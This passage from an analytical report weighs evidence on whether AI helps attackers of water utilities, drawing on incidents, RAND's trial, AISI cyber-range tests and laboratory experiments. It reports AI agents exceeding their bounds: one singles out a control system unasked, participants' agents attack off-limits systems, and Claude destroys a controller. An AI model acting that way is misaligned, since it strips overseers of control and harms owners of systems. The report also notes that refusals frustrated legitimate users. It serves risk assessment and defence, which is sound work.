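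Even if AI wrote every script, whether it reduced the expertise the hackers needed depends on what they could have written without it. This is unknown because the agencies did not identify the hackers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that several agencies referred questions to the NSA and the White House, neither of which replied before publication. If the hackers were novices, AI may have made the whole operation possible. If they belonged to an experienced group like CyberAv3ngers, which had tailored its files to different devices in 2023, AI may only have saved them time.

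Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of OT, agreed with the agencies. He told Greig that AI had made it easier for people who previously could not have written a working script to turn a published weakness into one. That is plausible given how well current models write software. But an attacker with a working script could still fail to cause harm, for the same reasons that the haphazard clicking in Muleshoe did.

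Siemens responded that it had not seen increased levels of attack (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Its bulletin to customers called the threat "potential", whereas the agencies had said "this is not a theoretical risk". Yet the same bulletin mentions that threat activity has intensified in OT generally. That could be consistent with Siemens seeing no increase in attacks if the company distinguishes attacks on its own products from hostile activity across the industry, or actual attacks from preparations for them.

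Siemens' reply is only weak evidence against the agencies' account. The controllers are on customers' premises, and some owners don't know theirs can be reached from outside, so Siemens would probably miss a lot of quiet reconnaissance. It also has an interest in reassuring its customers. But the reply is some evidence that AI-written scripts had not set off a large wave of attacks on Siemens equipment by August.

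NSA (2026) recommended traditional defences, such as isolating controllers from the internet and installing security updates. The agencies presented AI as a reason to act sooner, and their advice gives no sign that they thought AI required a new kind of protection.

### Why these cases can't measure uplift

None of the three cases includes a comparison with the same attackers working without AI. Dragos said that AI turned days or weeks of work into hours, but that relies on an expert estimate of how long the work normally takes, and nobody timed a similar intruder without AI. Gambit's finding that the Mexican intruder broke into some agencies manually is the closest to a comparison. It suggests that the intruder already had some skill, so AI may have helped less than one would think from the transcripts. But those agencies may have been easier targets, and the intruder may have used AI once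 inside them.

The cases are also a poor sample of how attackers use AI. Investigators learned about Monterrey because the intruder left the conversations in public view. A more careful attacker would have left only scripts, or nothing. Anthropic seems to have acted after Gambit raised the matter, although the intruder had been using its model for weeks. Even the company that holds the records can therefore miss misuse or notice it late.

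AI companies do search their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks. An earlier Anthropic study examined 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of those accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make attack tools. This is useful evidence of what people ask for, but it covers only people whom one company caught. It leaves out those whose requests looked innocent and anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

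Outsiders can't always check what a company finds in its records. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude for espionage against about 30 targets. Check Point notes that independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to confirm it. The Mexican case is more convincing partly because people outside Anthropic recovered the files.

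These gaps could make AI look either more or less useful to attackers than it is. Skilled attackers who cover their tracks are probably under-represented in the published cases, which would make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they are. But someone who gives up after a chatbot fails to help will rarely appear in a security firm's report, so the published cases may overstate how often AI gets people as far as it did in Monterrey.

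Signs of AI in code will also become less informative. Programmers now use AI for ordinary work, and criminals will probably do the same. Finding that a model wrote an attacker's script may soon be about as informative as finding that the attacker used a search engine. Investigators would then need to show that the attacker could not have managed without AI, which is much harder to determine from the code.

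Most of the investigators also have a commercial interest in their findings. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Darktrace sells AI-based security. Dragos sells monitoring for control networks, and it concluded from the Monterrey attack that utilities can't rely on prevention alone and need that kind of monitoring. The advice may well be right, but the only barrier Dragos describes as having stopped the intruder was a preventive one, a login the intruder couldn't get past.

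A commercial interest doesn't make a finding false. Dragos could have frightened more customers by agreeing with Darktrace about ZionSiphon, although dismissing a competitor's discovery can also advertise a company's expertise. The most reliable parts of these reports are those that someone with different interests has confirmed. For example, Anthropic acknowledged the misuse of Claude in Mexico even though this embarrassed the company.

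More investigations of this kind would show more clearly what attackers use AI for and where they get stuck, but not what the same people could have done without AI.

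## A randomised trial of AI help for less skilled attackers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI. The people without it should on average be about as able as the people with it, so their results can be used to estimate how the AI group would have done without AI. RAND, an American research organisation, ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that novices with AI did somewhat better on the easiest of three practice attacks, but almost nobody completed the harder ones. Most of the differences between people with and without AI could have arisen by chance.

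### How the trial worked

RAND tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. It wanted to study attackers below expert level, so the participants ranged from novices to technically trained people, some with a background in cybersecurity. About half (78 or 79 people) could use AI, and the rest could not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

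The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which people break into a practice system and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. They covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each a series of questions, and recorded how far people got in each chain and whether they completed it.

Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, according to RAND's follow-up paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot can explain a step or write some code, but the person still has to carry out the step and notice if it fails. The trial therefore measured what people could do with advice, and an AI agent can offer more than advice.

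### Small gains, mostly at the start

On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5. RAND thinks this may be an example of skill-levelling, a pattern in other studies where AI helps the least skilled people most. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so there was little to compare.

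AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If AI had made people better at every task, the benefit should have been more even across the chain.

AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Like most of the differences in completion rates, these were not statistically significant.

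### What "not significant" means here

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. Whether a result passes this test depends on how many people took part and how much AI helped them.

Suppose there are 25 novices in each group, and 48 percent finish with AI compared with 30 percent without it. Only the 18-point difference comes from RAND, and the other numbers are invented. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the trial with new people, is

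√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 25 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.136, or 13.6 points.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about minus 9 to plus 45 points. At the lower end, AI makes novices slightly less successful, and at the upper end it more than doubles their success rate. The best single estimate is still 18 points, but such a result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. It is therefore a mistake to cite the trial as proof that chatbots don't help novices, or to cite the 18 points as an established fact.

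A larger trial would narrow the interval. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the true success rate without AI and p₂ the true rate with it. The table applies this to some possible rates.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 65% | about 11 |
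| 30% | 48% | about 110 |
| 1% | 3% | about 760 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

RAND had fewer than 80 people in each half of the trial, even before dividing them by skill. The trial could therefore easily have missed a real 18-point effect among novices and had almost no chance of detecting a 5-point effect among technical participants.

The harder chains are even less informative. If AI tripled the chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, RAND could expect about one success among 78 people without AI and two among 78 with it. Nobody could distinguish that from luck, yet a tripling would matter if thousands of people were trying to attack utilities. A summer 2025 trial of AI help with laboratory biology, involving 153 novices, had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 percent completed the whole workflow with AI and 6.6 percent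 with only the internet, or about four people compared with five.

It is also uncertain whether AI helped novices more than technical participants. The estimated benefit was 13 points larger for novices (18 points, compared with 5), but this difference is less precise than either estimate. With 25 people in each of the four groups, its confidence interval would run from about minus 25 to plus 51 points. RAND is right to say only that its results "may be indicative" of skill-levelling.

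Small trials can also produce false positives, especially if they make many comparisons. Three chains and two levels of skill give six comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. An isolated significant result would therefore deserve some caution.

### Why speed and early help are hard to interpret

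The speed figures are also hard to interpret because they include only people who finished. RAND assigned AI at random among everyone who started, but AI may have affected who finished. If it helped some weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI were less able on average than those without it, and the true speed-up could be greater than 2.2 times. But so few novices may have finished that one or two very slow people account for much of the difference.

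Dropouts could also explain part of the onboarding pattern. Fewer novices reach the later questions, so a trial is less likely to detect a benefit there. Those who remain in the AI group may include people who would have failed the first question without it, which would make AI look less useful on later questions. RAND's interpretation is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if AI helped about equally at every stage.

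The little evidence from outside the trial mostly supports RAND's interpretation. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a computer science student who had never tried hacking and used an AI agent on practice challenges for almost a year. They concluded that the AI made it easier for her to start because it gave her an overview and some structure. But the student was one of the two researchers and had about six years of experience with computer systems, and the study had no comparison to show how she would have done without AI.

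### Refusals

About half of the participants with AI (roughly 39 people) had a model refuse to answer, and RAND found that refusals made participants less efficient. Because the trial tested the models with their safeguards in place, an equally capable model with weaker safeguards may help people more than these models did, and one with stronger safeguards may help them less.

It is unclear how much the refusals reduced uplift. Comparing people who got refusals with people who didn't would not answer this, because someone who gets further into an attack is more likely to ask for something a model won't provide. Refusals could therefore be correlated with success even if each one slowed people down.

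Safeguards also affect people with legitimate purposes. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, who used AI in a lawful 24-hour hacking contest. Several said the models' restrictions were the most frustrating part of using AI.

### Other trials with people

A newer trial found a much larger effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 people by experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The AI was an agent that could carry out the work, built on a model the researchers chose partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing.

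Experts awarded one to eight points for each weakness a participant demonstrated, depending on its seriousness. The average score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without it, and the person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 people got into the outer part of the network. Of the 20 people with AI, 13 (65 percent) went on to reach internal systems, compared with 3 of the 20 (15 percent) without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 24 to 76 if one ignores the pairing. Twenty people per group can be enough to detect an effect this large.

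In this trial, AI clearly made a difference after the initial entry, whereas RAND's novices benefited most at the start. Everyone in the newer trial managed the initial entry, so AI could not raise that success rate. Many of RAND's novices presumably struggled at the start, so AI had more room to help them there. Both results fit the idea that AI helps attackers most at the step where most attempts fail, as long as it is good enough to help with that step.

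Why the overall effect was so much larger in the newer trial is less clear. Its participants had an agent instead of a chatbot, a more recent model and fewer refusals. They may also have been more skilled, and they earned points for each weakness instead of having to complete a fixed chain. Any of these differences could matter, and the two trials can't separate their effects. Yu and colleagues also caution that they tested only one network and one AI setup. The highest individual score came from someone who worked without AI, so AI was not essential for success.

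Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI also attacked systems that the rules had put off limits, compared with two of the 20 without AI. Criminals wouldn't be bound by such rules, but the result is similar to the Monterrey case, where Claude singled out the control system without being asked.

The best support for skill-levelling comes from a study of how well people understand unfamiliar software. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, with AI available for only one of them, chosen at random. Each person served as their own comparison, which makes a small study more informative. AI increased the rate at which novices came to understand a program by about 98 percent, a statistically significant improvement, while experts hardly improved. There was no significant difference between novices with AI and experts,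 but with only 24 people in each group, this doesn't prove that AI made the novices as good.

The study is relevant to water because working out what a PLC's program does also means understanding someone else's software. The 2024 models it tested were good at recognising standard algorithms but less reliable on large or unusual code, and a program written for one town's pumps may be closer to the unusual code. Newer models are probably much better at this, but the study didn't test them, and reading a program is only part of understanding a plant.

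Data from a large online contest also suggest that weaker players gain most from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams without AI. About 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the others. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5 percent. However, the teams were not assigned at random, and people who enter a contest with a working AI agent may be more skilled or committed than the average entrant, so part of the gap may not be due to AI.

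Tang and colleagues found that vague prompts and missing context often held contestants back. People with little expertise tended to repeat the same request in the hope of a better answer, although a few beginners learned enough from the AI to solve problems they couldn't have solved otherwise. The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift, but it suggests that poor prompting may be one reason RAND's novices gained less than might be expected from the models' abilities.

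In Meta's earlier study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on an attack exercise with a search engine and then another hour with a search engine and a Llama model. Because everyone used the model second, after an hour of practice and perhaps with some fatigue, researchers could not confidently attribute a change in performance to the model. RAND avoided this problem by comparing separate groups.

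### How far the results apply to water systems

As RAND describes them, the challenges didn't involve a PLC, an operator display or any physical process. They are most relevant to the second step of an attack on a utility, *get in*, and perhaps to the third, *reach the control equipment*. The trial provides no evidence about whether AI helps people understand a treatment plant, make harmful changes to it, or make those changes before staff intervene.

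Even a confirmed 18-point effect could therefore add different amounts of risk at different utilities. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of getting in from 30 to 48 percent, and the chance of then causing harm stays at 2 percent, the invented figure used earlier. The overall chance of harm would rise from 0.6 to 0.96 percent. The increase would be smaller at a utility with an exposed device, where novices can already get in.

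The participants were also volunteers, who lost nothing by giving up. A real attacker with a grudge or a political cause might keep trying without encouragement from a chatbot, which would make onboarding less important. But AI could lead people to attempt attacks they would never otherwise have started. RAND's trial couldn't detect this, because everyone in it had already agreed to try.

Eight hours is short compared with real campaigns. CyberAv3ngers seem to have prepared for about 18 months, and the intruder in Mexico used AI for weeks. More time might narrow the gap by letting people without AI read manuals and find someone to teach them, as the novices of Sector16 apparently did. But people with AI could use the extra time too, so it isn't clear whether a longer trial would narrow or widen the gap.

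The practice systems had no staff defending them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that such tests also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. Succeeding in the trial is therefore easier than succeeding against a well-staffed plant, but the lack of defenders may be fairly realistic for many small utilities until something visibly goes wrong.

The trial's most important limitation is the age of its models. RAND later gave the same challenges to an AI agent running on models available in April 2026, and the agent solved each one in under an hour with little human help. Models have improved further since then, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest practice network the UK institute has built. The trial is still useful evidence of what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but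 its finding that novices almost always failed at the harder chains is not a reason to expect them to fail with an agent today.

### RAND's recommendations

RAND advises AI developers to prevent their models from enabling new attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. The advice fits the onboarding finding because it focuses on people who could not otherwise get started. It is hard to follow because a novice attacker's questions about networks are the same ones any student would ask. Refusing to answer them would do a lot of harm to legitimate users for an uncertain gain in security.

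RAND advises companies' security teams to keep fixing known software flaws and to prepare for more persistent attackers. Such attackers would be a particular problem for small utilities with few staff.

RAND recommends that researchers adopt common measures of uplift, routinely study people working with AI and give more attention to bottlenecks. It also recommends that AI companies and security analysts build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to actual attacks. The database could connect what victims see with what intruders asked a model, except when the intruders ran an open-weight model.

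RAND thinks regulators should require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. Trials with people would be a slow way to produce these reports. RAND finished its trial in January 2026 and published the results in late May. By then, the agent in its follow-up had solved the challenges that almost all of the participants failed.

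## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks and plants

Researchers outside RAND have also tested AI agents, often on much longer tasks. They use cyber ranges, which are isolated networks for practising attack and defence. The agent usually works alone, so the results depend little on the skill of the person who starts it. By December 2026, the best agents took over a fairly well-protected office network in every run they finished. There is much less evidence about plants. The best published result on a simulated industrial system seems to be 3 successes in 10 attempts, by a model from the spring.

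### An office network and an industrial one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for which RAND ran its trial, built two ranges and has used them to compare models. "The Last Ones" simulates a small company network with about 20 computers. Taking control of the whole network takes 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent starts both attacks with access to the network, so neither range tests whether it could break in from outside.

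AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the office attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. Those steps would have taken an expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so the last ten steps contained more than half of the work. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

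AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model completed the office attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, as many as the best run in the earlier paper. It couldn't complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the parts that involve ordinary IT. As AISI cautioned, this failure doesn't prove that the model is weak at attacking OT.

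AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished the office attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Seven models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Early in the year | Best run 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
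| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | The newest of the seven models | Early in the year | Average of 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | Not finished |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

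Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could finish the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers can reset a range after each failure, but at a real plant a failed attempt may break something or alert the staff, which could make the next one harder.

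The Cooling Tower score is also out of date. AI companies have released several stronger models since May that would probably score higher, but AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer result for this range.

### Buying more steps

Agents get further when they have more tokens to spend. AISI found that performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

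The constants a and b differ between models, and each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about b steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of the office attack with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so b was about 6. AISI found no sign of a plateau up to 100 million tokens.

A larger token budget matters for less skilled attackers because it requires no extra knowledge. A run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but the cost of further progress rises steeply. If the same trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 500 times as many tokens to finish the attack, at a cost of about $40,000. The trend might well not continue that far, since the later steps take more work and an agent can get stuck permanently. Mythos Preview sometimes finished with 100 million tokens, so a better model helped more on this task than a much larger budget would have.

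AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the faster trend predicted. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the tests could no longer measure their limits. Those estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and on few timed experts.

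### A harder network

AISI had expected undefended ranges to soon become too easy to show differences between the best models, so it built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the agent to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

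AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

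As well as using existing tools, the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this on its earlier ranges. Such skills are relevant to water because every plant's controls are a little different. But Zero Energy was an office network with no pumps, controllers or treatment process. Working out an unfamiliar computer system is only indirect evidence that an agent could work out an unfamiliar plant.

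*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other limitations. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't represent what an ordinary customer could get from them. A mistake in setting up the range gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that water utilities usually have.

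Other tests suggest that agents have improved more at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation from outside OpenAI, found that the model succeeded at every simulated network attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94 percent. The two models were almost equal at evading detection, at 52 and 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. "Hardened" has no standard meaning, and the two tests probably define it differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict Zero Energy.

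*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, had reported less impressive results in June. Agents completed a fair share of the tasks, but their results varied a lot from run to run, they struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and they left warning signs when they faced defences. The Astra results show that the first two problems have become much smaller on at least one network, but Irregular's scores give less reason to think that agents now leave fewer warning signs.

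### Nobody was watching

The most important thing these ranges lack is a person who responds to the attack. On AISI's two original ranges, setting off an alarm had no consequences for the agent. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system investigating what the protection detected. Sperisen and colleagues concluded from RAND's follow-up that tests of offensive ability should include active defenders, and AISI has said it plans to add them.

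Even mediocre defenders could greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff have a 20 percent chance of catching an intruder at each of seven steps. Only 21 percent of attempts would get through all seven unnoticed (0.8⁷), so an agent that would succeed 30 percent of the time without defenders would succeed about 6 percent of the time with them. A large utility that monitors its network might catch intruders more often than this. A utility with one employee might have almost no chance of catching one until a pump stopped, and the undefended range would then be a reasonable model of the early steps.

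An AI agent that finishes Cooling Tower has completed a simulated attack on a control system. This doesn't show that an operator would have failed to switch to manual control, or that the water tower would have run dry before the operator did. Manual control and stored water have limited the harm in most real incidents, and a range made of computers can't easily represent them.

### A simulated water plant

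Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, came closer to a test on a water system. In the summer of 2025, its researchers used an AI agent to attack a detailed treatment-plant simulation that the laboratory runs for CISA. They wanted to help defenders, such as a utility or its advisers, replay known attacks to check whether new protections stop them. Rebuilding an attack by hand usually takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

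The researchers gave the agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, a written description of an attack. The agent turned it into a sequence of actions and carried them out with tools the researchers had prepared. When an action failed, the agent looked for a fix. In one run, a prepared tool stopped working and the agent substituted a different known technique by itself, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. PNNL estimated that the work for an attack with more than 100 steps took three hours instead of several weeks.

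The agent probably saved time, but the amount is uncertain because the weeks of work without it are an estimate, and nobody timed a comparable team working without the agent. PNNL and Anthropic also didn't report how many attempts failed or what the attacks did to the simulated treatment process.

More importantly, the PNNL agent didn't have to devise the attack. It had a description of what to do and tools made by specialists, and this help probably explains much of its success. The newest models in AISI's early comparison were more advanced than Claude Sonnet 4, yet they completed fewer than two of Cooling Tower's seven steps on average, although the two laboratories counted steps differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can save experts a great deal of time, but weak evidence about what it can do for someone who has no plan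 and doesn't understand the plant, as seems to have been true of many intruders in earlier incidents.

### A controller in the laboratory

Forescout tested a much narrower task in September 2026, on a physical device. Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of PLC, and Claude was able to adapt it to a similar model, but only with a lot of help. A researcher had to steer it away from dead ends, correct false leads and explain parts of the device's software. An early attempt produced an attack that didn't work, and the team had to switch to a stronger version of Claude partway through. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74.

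When the team then tried to extend the attack, Claude permanently disabled the controller. Forescout conceded that the same researcher could have adapted the original attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the device, so AI may have hindered that researcher. A beginner might have gained more in principle, since they would have had no chance alone, but couldn't have supplied the guidance Claude needed. Daniel dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed the researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how".

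This is one attempt on one device, with models that were no longer the best available, but it suggests that results on office networks may not carry over to controllers. Models can learn from a lot of public material about office computers, and Forescout's earlier successes with AI involved software whose source code the agent could read. A controller's software is usually closed, and the agent can see little of what happens inside the device when something goes wrong.

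Breaking the controller would be a failure for an attacker who wanted precise control of a pump, but the utility would still have to run the equipment by hand until it found a replacement. Error-prone agents may therefore be better suited to the kind of disruption that utilities suffered in July than to deliberately changing water quality.

Forescout's main concern is that AI agents could make attacks easier to repeat. A specialist can adapt an attack to one device at a time, but many copies of an agent could work on many devices at once if they no longer needed an expert's help. The experiment doesn't show how soon that will happen. For now, the company expects attackers to prefer easier methods, and the July campaign fits that expectation.

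### The software around the model

How much preparation people do also affects how much one can learn from comparing models. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models on a defended office network. Each had to issue commands without a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and keeps it on task. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80 and the runner-up scored 49. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13.

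Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 a harness, and it rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the risk comes from the whole system of model, harness and tools, so testing models alone understates it. An addendum with newer models has since revised the rankings, so the original order matters even less than the effect of the harness.

In this comparison, "rivalled" is less precise than a score, and a fairer test would have given Mythos and the other models the same harness too. The model still matters. In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, one generation of models failed every time and the next succeeded every time. A harness may help most when a model has the necessary knowledge but loses track of a long task.

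A good harness also contains the knowledge of the people who wrote it. Experts have to build it once, but others can then use it without the same expertise, much as criminals already do with ready-made attack tools. A novice with a weaker model and someone else's harness could therefore be more dangerous than one would expect from the model's score alone. AISI's scores may likewise understate what the models it tested could do in more elaborate setups, as the institute acknowledges.

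Booz Allen published the index alongside a product it sells for disrupting autonomous attacks, and claimed that coordinated defences of this kind had cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests. The harness result is more believable than that figure because it undermines the ranking the firm was publicising and is consistent with PNNL's experience with prepared tools.

### Open-weight models, a few months behind

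Most of the models with the best scores are closed, meaning that people can use them only through services their developers control. The developers can therefore monitor requests, block some of them and ban accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after the intrusions in Mexico. They can also strengthen their safeguards over time. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

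A company gives up most of these options when it releases an open-weight model. It can't see what users ask, ban users or recall downloaded copies. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training easily. Company safeguards can therefore delay widespread access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on short tasks. On the ranges, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gave the range results less weight because it had only a few ranges.

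Two later estimates are similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model whose weights became public in November had matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, while freely available models had become more capable.

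Mythos 5 came out after the version of Mythos Preview that finished Cooling Tower, so an open-weight model can probably finish that range at least some of the time. Nobody seems to have published such a result. If the 4-to-7-month lag continues, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

Price won't deter many attackers either. AISI estimated that one attempt at a range using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which got less far. The hardware needed to run the largest open-weight models privately is expensive, but attackers can rent it. Booz Allen had not tested open-weight models with a good harness, but thought it likely that fully capable combinations of the two already existed.

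Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The same work would be harder for water equipment, as it was for Forescout, because a controller's code, unlike Firefox's, usually isn't public. But attackers could have more time, since a utility may leave a known flaw open for months or years, whereas browsers update themselves within days.

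A few months' warning is enough time to take an exposed device off the internet, if someone knows the device is there, but far too little to replace old control equipment.

### Could a small utility use the same tools?

An agent that can find a way through a network can also show the owner what to fix. PNNL's method lets defenders replay an attack, strengthen the plant's defenses and try the attack again. According to the laboratory, companies that have paid to reconstruct an attack have little reason to share the results with other potential targets. If reconstruction takes only hours, a public laboratory could do it once and share the results with every utility that has similar equipment. Many small systems might then benefit without using AI themselves.

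A small utility would find it much harder to run such tests alone. The price of the model is a minor obstacle, since even the median Zero Energy run cost less than $200. But PNNL's researchers had a simulated plant to attack and the expertise to judge the results. A town with 600 customers has only its working plant, where an agent that damaged a controller would cause the disruption the test was meant to prevent. Agents may also stray beyond their instructions. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, most of the people using an agent attacked systems that the rules had put off limits. Forescout recommends that security teams use AI for tasks such as assessing new warnings, but that experts, whom few small utilities employ, check its output and make the decisions that affect safety.

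A chatbot could still help with safer tasks, such as explaining a federal alert or drafting an emergency plan. That might save time for an operator who looks after several towns. In the free training pilot, though, twice as many participants cited a lack of security staff as a lack of guidance, and a chatbot mainly offers guidance. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI makes small utilities more secure.

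Outside help is more promising. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House had launched Project Watershed 250, in which private-sector experts help water utilities protect their control systems. If AI lets each expert review utilities faster, the programme could reach more small ones, though someone would still have to visit the sites and change the equipment.

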